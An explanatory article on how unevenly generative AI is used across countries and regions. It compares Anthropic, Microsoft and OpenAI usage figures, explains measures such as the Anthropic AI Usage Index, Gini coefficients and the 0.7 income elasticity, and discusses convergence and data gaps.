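# Geographic Concentration of AI Use, National Income and Regional Inequality

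## What is measured, and the two questions asked

People in some countries, and in some regions within a country, use artificial intelligence far more than people elsewhere. Much of the evidence dates from 2025 onwards, when companies that sell generative AI (software such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which produces text, images or code) began to publish estimates of use by country. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's figures for the second quarter of 2026, put the share of working-age people who use these tools at 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South, Microsoft's names for a richer and a poorer group of economies.

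Economists are interested in the geographic pattern of AI use because AI looks like a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, can be used across most of the economy. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* describes AI as depending on three older general-purpose technologies, electricity, connectivity and computing, and as spreading slowest where those are missing. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has pointed out that electrification and the combustion engine brought both vast growth and a great divergence in living standards.

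### Use and gains

Public discussion often confuses two questions, where people use AI and where the gains from that use go, whether as output, wages, profits or lower prices. In January 2026, after Anthropic published new country figures, the Financial Times ran the headline "Rich countries' greater use of AI risks deepening inequality, Anthropic warns." A blog post that month, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), objected that the company had not estimated any effect on countries' productivity, wages, output or investment, and called the inference from usage to living standards "a hypothesis in search of evidence".

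Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that benefits may concentrate in already-rich regions if productivity gains are larger in the economies that use AI most. Usage records alone cannot show whether the gains are larger there.

Countries can differ widely in AI use without any change in their relative incomes. Suppose that 30% of workers in a rich country use AI and that each of them produces 10% more as a result. If those workers are otherwise average, output rises by about 3%. In a poor country only 10% of workers use AI, but each produces 30% more, perhaps because they had less expert help before. Output there also rises by about 3%, so the ratio of the two countries' incomes stays the same even though use differs threefold. If the poor country's users gained only 10% each, its output would rise by about 1%, and the rich country's income would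 grow relative to the poor country's.

Much therefore depends on the gain per user, for which the usage records offer only indirect and conflicting evidence. An Anthropic brief on India estimated that Indian users finish in about 15 minutes tasks that would otherwise take them 3.8 hours, a 15-fold speedup against 12-fold worldwide. Claude made those time estimates itself, and because software work accounts for 45% of Indian use, they describe a narrow and skilled group. However, Anthropic's January report *Economic primitives* (2026) found that the schooling needed to understand a user's prompt matched the schooling needed to understand Claude's reply almost perfectly, so better-educated countries may get more from each use. People may also improve with practice. Anthropic's March report *Learning curves* (2026) found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful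 conversations more often, by about four percentage points after allowing for task, model and country. If practice explains this difference, early leads could be self-reinforcing, but it may only reflect more able people signing up first.

Much AI use does not directly affect output. In November 2025, Anthropic classified 46% of Claude conversations as work and the rest as coursework or personal matters. Where AI does speed up work, the place that uses it may not keep the gain. When a programmer in Pune finishes a job for a client in Ohio in half the time, the benefit stays in India if the price of the job stays the same and moves to Ohio if the price falls. Either way, some of it goes to the AI company in fees.

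### What to count

Every figure for AI use has a numerator (what the researcher counted) and a denominator (what the researcher divided it by), and the choice of each affects which places appear to be ahead.

The simplest numerator is the number of users. Microsoft reports AI diffusion, or more plainly the AI user share, which *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) defines as the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product in the period. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how Microsoft calculates it. Microsoft starts with Windows computers whose owners share diagnostic data and works out what fraction of regular users visit AI sites. It multiplies this by the estimated share of people who have a computer or tablet, scales the result up for phones, and subtracts an allowance for people who use AI on both. If 30%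 of Windows users visit AI sites and half the population has a computer or tablet, the desktop share is 15%. If the phone estimate is 10%, the allowance for overlap is 1.5% and the final figure is 23.5%.

This estimate relies on several guesses. Where unusually few people share their data, as in parts of Europe, Misra and colleagues pull the country's figure toward the world average by blending the two. According to the notes to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026), the count covers only selected websites and apps, not AI built into office or company software, and data are thin for Russia, Iran and parts of China. Any count of users also gives someone who asked a chatbot a single question the same weight as someone who works with one all day.

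Anthropic counts conversations instead. For each of its geographic reports, it has drawn about a million at random from Claude's consumer service and assigned them to countries by IP address. Heavy users therefore count for more than light ones, which seems to suit questions about output but not questions about access. Because the data cover only Claude, a low count may mean that people in a country prefer ChatGPT or a local rival.

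Conversations also differ in how much work they involve. Anthropic (2026), in its June report, acknowledged that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because Claude increasingly carries out long tasks on its own. When people had Claude write a blog post in chat, the typical exchange took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical session in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, contained one human prompt. An alternative is to count tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. This would probably give more weight to places with many well-paid professionals, since conversations about the best-paid third of occupations use roughly twice as many tokens as those about the worst-paid third.

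A count of paid accounts picks out more committed users. It also follows income almost by construction, because the same subscription fee is a larger share of a smaller wage. Surveys of firms produce much higher figures than counts of users. In one paper, Misra and colleagues put the world's AI user share at 15% and cite a survey in which 78% of companies use AI in at least one part of the business. The figures are compatible because a company with ten thousand employees counts as a user even if only one department uses AI.

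Changing only the numerator, from users to conversations, can reorder a ranking of countries. In 2025 the United States ranked 23rd on Microsoft's count of users, behind France, Spain and Hungary. It was among the leaders on Anthropic's count of conversations per person, with nearly twice the rate of France.

### What to divide by

Measures of total AI use favor countries with large populations. India accounted for 5.8% of Claude conversations in November 2025, second only to the United States, but ranked 101st of 116 countries after Anthropic adjusted for working-age population.

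Both companies divide by the population aged 15 to 64. Misra and colleagues say they chose this range because it is the international standard for labour statistics and few people over 65 use AI. Dividing by workers instead would raise the score of places where many adults have no job. Dividing by internet users would change the results more. If 10% of a poor country's working-age people use AI and only 25% are online, then 40% of those online use it, the same as in a rich country where 38% use AI and 95% are online. The 40% figure helps measure demand among people who have a connection, while the 10% figure is closer to what matters for the whole economy.

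Anthropic expresses its count as the Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI):

AUI = a place's share of Claude use ÷ its share of the working-age population

The index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A country with 2% of use and 1% of the population scores 2, one with 1% of use and 4% of the population scores 0.25, and a score of 1 means use is in proportion to population. If every country doubled its use, no score would change, and a country's score can fall even as its use grows if use grows faster elsewhere. For American states, Anthropic computes the index against the national total, so state and country scores are not directly comparable. A state that scores 1 in a country that scores 3 uses Claude at three times the world rate.

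### Unevenness and the link with income

The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient measure how unevenly use is spread. The Lorenz curve ranks places from lowest to highest use per person and plots the running share of total use against the running share of population. If use per person is the same everywhere, the curve is a straight diagonal line. The more uneven the use, the further the curve falls below that line. The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the total area under the diagonal. It runs from 0, where all places have equal use per person, to 1, where one place has all the use. If two regions have equal populations and one has 80% of the use, the Gini coefficient is 0.3.

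Anthropic draws the curve over AUI scores and gives each place equal weight, whatever its size, so New Zealand counts as much as India. If three places score 1, 1 and 4, the top one has two-thirds of "population-adjusted" use, even if it is a small town. A Gini coefficient computed this way measures inequality among countries, and it can rise or fall with little change for most of the world's people.

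Researchers usually measure the link between AI use and income with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. Income here means GDP per capita, the value of a place's yearly output divided by its population. Appel and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.7 across countries, so 1% more GDP per capita goes with 0.7% more Claude use per person. At that elasticity, a country ten times as rich as another would have about five times the use per person, since 10 to the power 0.7 is roughly 5.

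If countries with ten times the output have five times the AI use, they have half as much use per dollar of output, so poorer countries would tend to rank higher on that measure. An elasticity is the slope of a line fitted through scattered points. Individual countries can lie far from the line, and the slope alone is not evidence that income causes use.

### Convergence

A gap can be measured in absolute or relative terms, and the two measures often change differently. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the AI user share rose from 27.5% to 28.8% in the Global North and from 15.4% to 16.2% in the Global South. The absolute gap grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points. The relative gap, the ratio of the North's share to the South's, went from 1.79 to 1.78, which is no change after allowing for rounding.

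Reports of a widening divide usually compare growth in percentage points. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) describes adoption as growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South, by 2.8 points against 1.3. Relative to each group's starting level, adoption grew about 11% in the North and 9% in the South, so the relative gap also widened that quarter, but by much less than "twice as fast" suggests. While a technology is young, equal percentage growth in both groups widens the absolute gap. Because user shares cannot pass 100%, that gap must eventually narrow if adoption keeps rising in the group that is behind. Incomes have no such ceiling. If countries with incomes of $60,000 and $6,000 both grow by 3%, the difference between them widens by $1,620 while the ratio stays at ten.

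Convergence means that the relative gap in AI use or income is shrinking, and divergence means that it is growing. Either can happen in AI use without happening in income, and vice versa.

The speed of convergence is often given as a half-life, the time it takes for half of the relative gap to close. Anthropic models each place's AUI as moving a fixed fraction of the way toward 1 every three months, with the distance measured in logarithms. If that distance shrinks by 1% each quarter, the half-life is about 17 years, and a place that starts at 2 would fall to about 1.4 after 17 years and 1.1 after 50. Anthropic chose that example because it resembles the pace at which important technologies spread across the United States in the twentieth century. Because the model assumes that every place is heading for equal use, it can be used to estimate how fast places get there but not to test whether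 they will.

### Between countries, regions and people

Inequality between countries is the gap between national averages, and inequality between regions is the gap between places inside one country. The two can move in opposite directions. Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi together account for more than half of India's Claude use. If those four pulled further ahead of the rest of India, the country could catch up with richer ones while the gaps inside it grew. Inequality between people, such as a software engineer and a cleaner in the same city, is a third kind. It matters to the geography of AI mainly because places differ in the kinds of workers they have.

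## Company usage records: how unevenly AI is used across countries

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish regular figures on AI use by country. Anthropic has found a wide gap between rich and poor countries, which grew slightly in early 2026. Microsoft has found a narrower gap that is growing in percentage points, while OpenAI has stressed that use is growing fast in poorer countries. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the companies count different things.

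### How each company builds its figures

Anthropic's country figures come from samples of a million Claude conversations, each from a single week. For the sample from 13 to 20 November 2025, Appel and colleagues excluded conversations that the company had flagged as possible breaches of its safety rules. They also excluded traffic from hosting companies and from VPNs, which hide a user's location by routing traffic through another place. To protect privacy, Anthropic dropped countries with very few conversations or accounts, and most of its comparisons cover only places with at least 200 conversations in the sample. Fewer than 120 countries met that threshold in November.

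A sample of a million conversations includes few from small or poor countries. If a country has 200 conversations in the sample, chance alone typically moves the count by about 7% either way. If 20% of those conversations are coursework, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 26%. Abusive traffic can also distort a single week's data. Anthropic placed Seychelles in the middle of its August 2025 ranking, then removed it from the November analysis because much of the traffic from there was abusive.

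According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), Microsoft's estimate starts from Windows computers and is adjusted for phones, and the latest edition covers 147 economies. In countries where few people own a computer, most of the estimate comes from the phone adjustment, which is an assumption rather than a count, so the figures are probably least reliable for the poorest countries.

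OpenAI's data series, OpenAI Signals, ranks countries by the number of ChatGPT messages per person. It leaves out countries with too little data and those where OpenAI does not operate, and an earlier version also left out countries with fewer than five million people. The rankings don't show how far apart countries are, so a country that climbs nine places may have doubled its use or may have narrowly passed nine countries with similar use. The series also covers only individual plans, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), so it excludes use through employers' accounts. This probably understates use in richer countries, where more employers can afford such accounts.

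Economists at the OECD and the World Bank have used web traffic data, which can cover several rival chatbots, to avoid relying on any one AI company. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* draws on estimates of website visits from the firm Similarweb. Such estimates leave out phone apps, which matter most where people go online mainly by phone.

The three company datasets do not cover the same countries. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) matched them to a list of 141 countries and could use Anthropic's data for 114 of them, Microsoft's for 106 and OpenAI's for 88. Countries with little data, which are often poor, are the most likely to be left out.

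### Claude use by country

In August 2025, Israel had the highest Anthropic AI Usage Index, at 7.0, followed by Singapore (4.6), Australia (4.1), New Zealand (4.1) and South Korea (3.7). The United States scored 3.6 and the United Kingdom 2.7, while France, Japan and Germany were all close to 1.9. Bolivia scored 0.48, Indonesia 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Working-age Israelis therefore used Claude about 35 times as much per person as working-age Nigerians. Anthropic's lowest group with any recorded use contained 53 countries, with scores between 0.01 and 0.36. Another 25 countries had no conversations in the sample.

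A score of 1 seems to mean average use among the countries where Anthropic offers Claude, rather than average use worldwide. The United States had 21.6% of Claude conversations that month and a score of 3.62, which implies that Anthropic gave it 6% of the working-age population. Its real share of the world's working-age people is about 4%. The same calculation gives India 27%, when its real share is under 20%. Both shares are probably too high because Anthropic counts only the population of countries with access, which exclude China. The scores therefore seem to understate the gap between people with access to Claude and the world as a whole.

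Appel and colleagues found no evidence that, by November 2025, low-use countries were catching up or high-use countries were pulling away. However, India's share of all conversations fell from 7.2% to 5.8%.

In February 2026 the distribution became slightly more uneven. Anthropic reported that the 20 countries with the highest scores now had 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%, and that the Gini coefficient had risen. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of the full report, gives the increase as 0.46 to 0.50. Over the same months, use became more even among American states.

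Both statistics weight every country equally, so growth in a populous country barely changes them. If Indians had doubled their use of Claude in August, they would have added about 0.27 to the sum of all countries' scores. New Zealanders would have added as much by raising their use by 7%, though India has nearly a billion working-age people and New Zealand has fewer than four million. The coefficient can therefore rise even when most of the world's new users live in poor countries.

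The February rise also may not have been the start of a trend. The sample week, 5 to 12 February, fell during school holidays in some countries and overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising, which brought in many first-time users. Coursework makes up a larger share of Claude use in poorer countries, so a school break there would lower their scores for reasons unrelated to access or income.

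Programmers have also been moving from the Claude chat service to Claude Code, and the country figures include the chat service but not Claude Code. If Indian developers have made that switch, India's score could have fallen even as their use of Claude grew. Computing and mathematical tasks fell from 40% of chat conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November. This drop is consistent with such a switch but does not prove that it explains India's decline.

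The main text of Anthropic's June 2026 report does not include a newer Gini coefficient for countries. For that report, Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with continuous sampling and began counting conversations in Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks, as well as ordinary chats. Any later country figures will therefore not be strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

### Microsoft's North and South

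Microsoft has published user shares for the Global North and the Global South since the first half of 2025. The most recent figures, for the second quarter of 2026, came out on 21 September.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap, percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
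| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap between the user shares in the North and South grew by almost three percentage points in about a year, while the ratio between them barely changed. Over the whole period, the user share rose by 26% in the North and 24% in the South, so the South fell only slightly behind in relative terms. Press accounts of the September report, including IT之家's, described the gap as widening. That is correct in percentage points, and it matters for how many more people in every hundred use AI in the North than in the South.

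The South gained 3.1 percentage points between the first half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. If it keeps gaining points at that pace, or keeps growing at the same percentage rate, it would reach 22.9%, the North's level in early 2025, some time in 2028. That would put the South about three years behind the North. This lag is short compared with those of earlier general-purpose technologies, which often took decades to reach poor countries, but it measures only the number of users, not how much they use AI.

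Microsoft's figures also imply that the South has roughly two-thirds of the world's AI users and supplied about seven in ten of the users added in the second quarter. The user share that quarter was 18.8% worldwide, 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South, so the North must hold about a fifth of the working-age population. A population-weighted Gini coefficient for the two groups is only about 0.11, far below the 0.50 for Claude, though the real one must be higher because this figure ignores differences within each group. The gap with Claude arises partly because the Microsoft figure counts users instead of conversations, and partly because it is weighted by population instead of treating each country equally.

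User shares vary widely within each group. In the second quarter, Singapore's share was 64.3%, Ireland, France and Norway were close to 50%, and the United States ranked 21st with 33.0%. The United Arab Emirates had the highest share, but accounts of the same report differ on the figure. IT之家 gives 70.1%, while RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026), a Thai news report, gives 73.3%. Thailand's share was 13.4%, about a fifth of Singapore's.

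Countries can move quickly in this ranking. South Korea climbed from 25th to 18th during the second half of 2025 and to 12th by the second quarter of 2026, when its user share reached 40.6%. Microsoft attributed the first jump to government policy, models that had become better at Korean, and features that became popular. Japan had the largest proportional increase in the second quarter, from 22.5% to 24.7%. Both countries were already rich, and a sudden change in income cannot explain much of either rise.

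### ChatGPT's growth in poorer countries

OpenAI's data appear more encouraging. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, published in September 2025, reported that by May of that year adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. OpenAI's figures for 2026 show a similar pattern. Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Users Are Now Mostly Non-English* that growth was fastest in Africa and Asia and that most active users on consumer plans now write in languages other than English.

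The gap between countries can widen even when use grows faster in poorer ones. Suppose 2% of people in a poor country use ChatGPT and the number grows by 40% a year, while 30% use it in a rich country and the number grows by 10%. After a year the shares are 2.8% and 33%. The ratio has fallen from 15 to about 12, which is convergence, but the gap has widened from 28 to 30 percentage points.

That does not fully reconcile OpenAI's finding with Microsoft's, because the ratio between Microsoft's two groups has not fallen either. One possible reason is that the lowest-income countries have only a small part of the South's population, so rapid growth there hardly affects the average. India is harder to explain. OpenAI's managing director for India, Prabhjeet Singh, said in November 2026 that India had more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country and that the number had doubled since January.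 EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) notes that Singh gave neither the starting nor the current figure. India has nearly a quarter of the South's working-age people, so growth on that scale should eventually raise the South's user share. The growth may be mostly on phones, where Microsoft's method has the least data.

In OpenAI's ranking of countries by messages per person, the fastest risers in the first quarter of 2026 included the Dominican Republic (53rd to 44th), Haiti (91st to 82nd) and Japan (43rd to 35th). OpenAI cautions that these are changes in relative position, not in total use. The rise of both Haiti and Japan is some evidence that ChatGPT is spreading beyond its first markets, but weak evidence that poor countries as a group are catching up.

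User counts are also a poor measure of how much each person gets from AI, and that gap may be closing more slowly. Singh described converting Indian users into paying subscribers as a challenge, so most of them are probably on free or cheap plans, which tend to allow less use of the strongest models. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) compared more than 70 countries with high ChatGPT use and found that some used three times as much of ChatGPT's "thinking capabilities" per person as others. OpenAI uses this term for the more advanced features that people use for complex, multi-step work. It added that income alone did not explain the difference.

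### What people use AI for

People in poorer countries also tend to use AI for different things. Appel and colleagues had Claude sort each conversation in the November 2025 sample into work, coursework or personal use. Coursework made up a larger share in lower-income countries, while work and personal use made up larger shares in higher-income ones. Indonesia had an especially high share of coursework, and Brazil and the Balkan countries had the highest shares of work. Microsoft researchers had earlier found that using AI for school is associated with lower national income and using it for leisure with higher income, so the pattern is probably not limited to Claude.

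Programming also makes up a larger share of AI use in countries where use is low. In August 2025 it made up over half of Claude use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. Anthropic found that requests for help developing mobile apps were 1.85 times as common in Vietnam as worldwide, and requests for help with cooking and meal planning were 1.43 times as common in the United States. Brazilians asked unusually often for translation and legal help, perhaps because Brazil's courts adopted AI early.

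Anthropic explains most of this by stage of adoption. The first people to take up a new tool are often technical workers with a valuable use for it, and casual users follow. In a country where few people use Claude, the early group still dominates. Differences between old and new accounts support this explanation. The schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rises by almost a year for each year since the user signed up, and personal conversations make up 38% of the total for people who joined a year ago, against 44% for the newest users. Appel and colleagues also suggest explanations unrelated to stage. A free account may be enough for homework but not for serious software work, and people with more leisure and a constant internet connection are freer to ask a chatbot about trivial things.

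If stage of adoption explains the differences between countries, the mix of uses in India or Indonesia should come to resemble the American mix as more people join. If money and connections explain them, it may not. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the worldwide mix shifted in the direction the first explanation predicts, with personal use rising from 35% to 42% of conversations and coursework falling from 19% to 12%. But some of the fall in coursework came from the school calendar, since a country's coursework share in any single week depends a good deal on whether students are on holiday. According to Anthropic, coursework dropped by 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on holiday and by 5 points where term was under way.

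People in countries with low use more often hand Claude a complete task, while people in countries with high use more often go back and forth with it. This difference remained after Anthropic adjusted for the mix of tasks. Personal conversations rise from about 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and the increase is largest in high-income countries.

The gap in AI use at work is the one relevant to output. It is probably about as wide as the gap in total use, even though a good part of the extra use in rich countries is for things like recipes and travel plans. Work's share of conversations was somewhat higher in richer countries, and Appel and colleagues found no tendency for it to rise or fall with a country's AUI. Using AI for coursework in poorer countries adds nothing to output now but could raise skills later.

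Claude is also an unusual product to use for comparing countries. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that coding help makes up 4.6% of ChatGPT requests and practical advice 28.1%. On Claude, computing and mathematical tasks account for 35% of conversations. The two companies define their categories differently, but definitions alone cannot explain a difference this large. Claude scores therefore partly reflect where programmers live. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) announced data on 165 kinds of work activity in nearly 100 countries, which should allow researchers to test how far the national patterns on Claude also hold for a product with a broader user base.

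### Gaps in the records

Some countries have low figures because a company does not serve them. An earlier version of OpenAI's data page lists Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela as countries where OpenAI does not operate. Leaving them out of a ranking is reasonable, but it means that neither OpenAI's figures nor Anthropic's can be used to measure AI use in China, which has close to a fifth of the world's working-age people.

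Claude and ChatGPT records also omit the use of Chinese models, such as those from DeepSeek, which offers a free chatbot and lets anyone download its models. Microsoft estimated that in 2025 people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions, so the Claude and ChatGPT records probably make poorer countries look further behind than they are. Microsoft's measure includes some Chinese services, but not models that people download and run on their own computers.

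VPNs also distort the figures. People in blocked countries often reach Claude or ChatGPT through a server abroad. Anthropic excludes the VPN traffic it recognises, which removes these people from the data. Traffic it fails to recognise counts toward the country where the server is located, which could inflate the score of a small, well-connected place such as Singapore. The size of this effect is unknown outside the company.

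Counts of accounts or devices miss people who share them. If four students share one ChatGPT login, they count as one user, and Microsoft's count of devices has the same problem when a family shares a computer. Anthropic avoids this problem by counting conversations. Sharing is presumably more common where a subscription costs a large part of a monthly wage, so counts of users are likely to understate use in poorer countries.

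Anthropic's country scores also leave out most business use, because they come from its consumer service and exclude traffic through its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. About three-quarters of API use is for work. If companies in rich countries account for most of this traffic, as seems likely, the gap in economically important use is wider than it appears in the consumer data. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), which compares Claude use with the kinds of jobs people do in 101 countries, similarly cautions that such usage figures measure conversations, not the work that people hand over.

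The companies also have an interest in what the figures show. OpenAI's January 2026 article on gaps between countries was written by George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for working with governments. Osborne warned that some countries risk falling behind "in ways that will be difficult to reverse" and presented new OpenAI initiatives to help them. Five months later the company was emphasising how global its user base had become. Both messages may be accurate, and both are useful to a company seeking national governments as partners. This is not a reason to think the numbers are wrong, but the companies choose which numbers to publish and in what form.

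Independent economists depend on the data that AI companies choose to publish. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Fan and Nguyen (2026) used five rounds of Anthropic data to estimate the labour costs that AI saves. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that a handful of AI companies hold the data on real use, and that their published analyses often answer the companies' own questions. In a pilot that year, three outside research groups designed their own studies of Claude use and analysed the results themselves, but Anthropic still collected the data.

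## How closely AI use follows national income, and why

In both Anthropic's and Microsoft's data, people in richer countries use AI more, though some countries differ greatly from this pattern. Income itself may not be the cause. Rich countries also tend to have better internet connections, more office jobs, and languages that AI models handle well, and each of these could raise AI use on its own.

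### The 0.7 elasticity

Appel and colleagues took the countries with at least 200 Claude conversations in the August 2025 sample, plotted each one's AUI against its GDP per working-age person, and fitted a straight line through the points. They used logarithmic scales, on which equal distances stand for equal ratios. The line has the form

ln(AUI) = a + 0.7 × ln(GDP per capita)

where ln is the natural logarithm and a is a constant that sets the height of the line. The slope, 0.7, is the elasticity. If one country is twice as rich as another, the line predicts that its people use Claude 2^0.7 times as much, or about 1.6 times, which is about a fifth less per dollar of output. Appel and colleagues found the same slope in the November data.

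Individual countries follow the line loosely. Indonesia's GDP per capita is about twice India's, so the line predicts an AUI 1.6 times as high; in August it was 1.3 times as high. Germany's GDP per capita is about 22 times India's, so the line predicts an AUI 8.7 times as high; it was 6.8 times as high. Israel and Germany have nearly the same GDP per capita, yet Israelis used Claude almost four times as much per person as Germans did.

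The 200-conversation minimum probably makes the regression line a little too flat. A poor country reaches the minimum only if it has a large population or unusually keen users, so the regression tends to leave out poor countries where few people use Claude.

### Microsoft's correlation and the $20,000 threshold

Misra and colleagues measured the link with income differently, using Spearman's rank correlation. This compares countries' order by GDP per capita with their order by AI user share, and it equals 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The result was 0.83, so richer countries quite consistently rank higher in user share. A rank correlation doesn't measure how much higher their use is, and the differences are much smaller on Microsoft's measure than on Anthropic's. Germany's user share in 2025 was 1.9 times India's, while its Claude use was 6.8 times India's. The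 gap may be larger for Claude because each user in rich countries uses it more, or because Claude is more popular there.

Microsoft's estimate depends partly on how many people own a computer or tablet, which rises with income, and this accounts for some of the 0.83. Lacking a computer or tablet is a barrier to AI use for people who have no device at all, but less of one where most people go online by phone.

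Microsoft has also said that the gap in AI use widens sharply in countries with a GDP per capita below $20,000. In its country table, the change around that threshold looks more gradual. Romania, Panama, Chile, Costa Rica and Bulgaria, with incomes between $15,000 and $20,000, had an average user share of 21%. Croatia, Greece, Hungary, Oman, Poland and Slovakia, with incomes between $20,000 and $25,000, averaged 23%. Use was much lower in countries far below the threshold, with user shares between 5% and 14% in Bangladesh, Cambodia, Côte d'Ivoire and India, where incomes were around $2,500.

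Plotting AI use against income in dollars can create the appearance of a threshold. If the user share rises by the same number of points each time income doubles, it rises by that amount three times between $2,500 and $20,000 but only twice between $20,000 and $80,000, so the graph climbs steeply and then flattens. Misra and colleagues saw a possible ceiling at a user share of 25% to 40%, given conditions in mid-2025. A year later, Norway, Ireland and France were all close to 50%, so any ceiling has already risen.

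### Does one line fit every country?

The most detailed criticism of the 0.7 figure came a few days after Anthropic repeated it in January 2026. In *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, Strauss (2026) of the AI Disclosures Project re-estimated the relationship from Anthropic's published data. Strauss split 114 countries into three equal groups by income and fitted a separate line to each.

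| Group of countries | Number | Slope | Predicted use if income doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 38 | 0.76 | 1.7 times |
| Middle income | 38 | 0.44 | 1.4 times |
| High income | 38 | 0.63 | 1.5 times |
| All countries | 114 | 0.69 | 1.6 times |

Income only weakly predicted AI use in the middle group of countries, which runs from South Africa, at about $9,300 per working-age person, to Poland, at about $38,200. In a blog post on the same data, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?*, Strauss reported that income explained only about 17% of the variation in use among these countries with Seychelles excluded. Strauss thought Anthropic should have excluded Seychelles, but Appel and colleagues had done so.

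Strauss also argued that Anthropic was overconfident. Anthropic's 95% confidence interval for the slope, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.61 to 0.77. Strauss used partial pooling, which gives each of the three groups its own slope but pulls the slopes toward a common average, and got an interval of 0.33 to 0.74. At the low end of that interval, a country ten times as rich as another would have about twice the use per person, instead of five times.

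The middle-income result is weaker than it looks. The richest country in the group has about four times the income of the poorest, a much narrower range than in the whole sample. Income nearly always explains less of the variation when its range is narrow. The estimate is also imprecise. With 37 countries and 17% of the variation explained, a standard calculation gives a confidence interval for the slope of roughly 0.1 to 0.8, which includes Anthropic's 0.7. Strauss got nearly the same slope from the August data, but largely for the same countries, so this is only limited confirmation.

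Strauss concluded that middle-income countries are adopting AI beyond what their income predicts, but a flatter slope does not show this. It only means that richer and poorer countries within the group differ less in use than the overall line would predict. The group as a whole could still lie above, below or on the line. In the blog post, Strauss noted that the countries' distances from the line changed direction between the August and November data, so any position above it was probably not stable. The argument that this group holds much of the world's population is also doubtful, because Strauss's low-income group includes India and Indonesia, and China is missing from the data.

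Changes over time gave little evidence that middle-income countries are catching up. Strauss found that median growth in Claude use between August and November was 14% in the middle-income group, 22% in the low-income group and 26% in the high-income group. Strauss suspected that Anthropic's finding of stable inequality obscured such differences, and the increase in concentration that Anthropic reported for February fits that suspicion.

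AI use rises with income in all three groups, most steeply among the poorest countries. Removing the most unusual countries changed the overall slope by only about 5%. However, the critique does show that 0.7 is an average and a poor basis for predicting AI use in a particular middle-income country.

### Countries far from the line

Singapore and the United States have similar incomes, but Singapore's AI user share was nearly twice as high in the second quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates' share was higher still, probably 73.3%. Some press accounts give 70.1%, but Microsoft published that figure for the first quarter. In the 2025 country table, Denmark's user share was 26.7% and Jordan's was 25.4%, although Danes are about fifteen times as rich as Jordanians.

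Microsoft credits access to technology, education and policy for high AI use in the UAE, Singapore, Norway and Ireland. This is plausible, but Microsoft picked these countries because they lead. A better test would also look for countries with similar policies and low use. Trust in AI may matter too. Middle East AI News' *UAE extends global lead in AI adoption* puts trust at about 67% in the UAE and 32% in the United States. Comparing two countries cannot show whether trust leads people to use AI or using AI builds trust. The UAE and Singapore are also small and highly urban, so a large American city might be a fairer comparison than the whole United States.

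Different countries stand out in each dataset. Israel led the world on Claude use in August 2025, at about three times the level Strauss's line predicted, but ranked twelfth on Microsoft's count of users. Strauss found the Gulf states well below the line for Claude, while the UAE and Qatar were in Microsoft's top ten. Some of these deviations must reflect which products people prefer, and a national policy cannot explain a lead that appears in only one dataset.

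### Electricity, internet and digital skills

Misra and colleagues describe AI use as the end of a funnel. People need electricity to get online, and a connection to pick up basic digital skills. Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026 show at which stages people in the Global South drop out. The last two rows give AI users as a share of people with a connection and as a share of people with the skills.

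| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| AI user share | 27.5% | 15.4% |
| AI users per 100 people online | 31 | 23 |
| AI users per 100 people with digital skills | 39 | 32 |

The share of people who use AI is 1.8 times as high in the North as in the South. Among people online, the ratio is 1.3, so the difference in internet access arithmetically accounts for a little over half of the relative gap. Among people with digital skills, the ratio is 1.2. Electricity seems to matter much less today, because most people in the South have it. These calculations are rough because the internet figures are older than the AI figures and cover a different age range.

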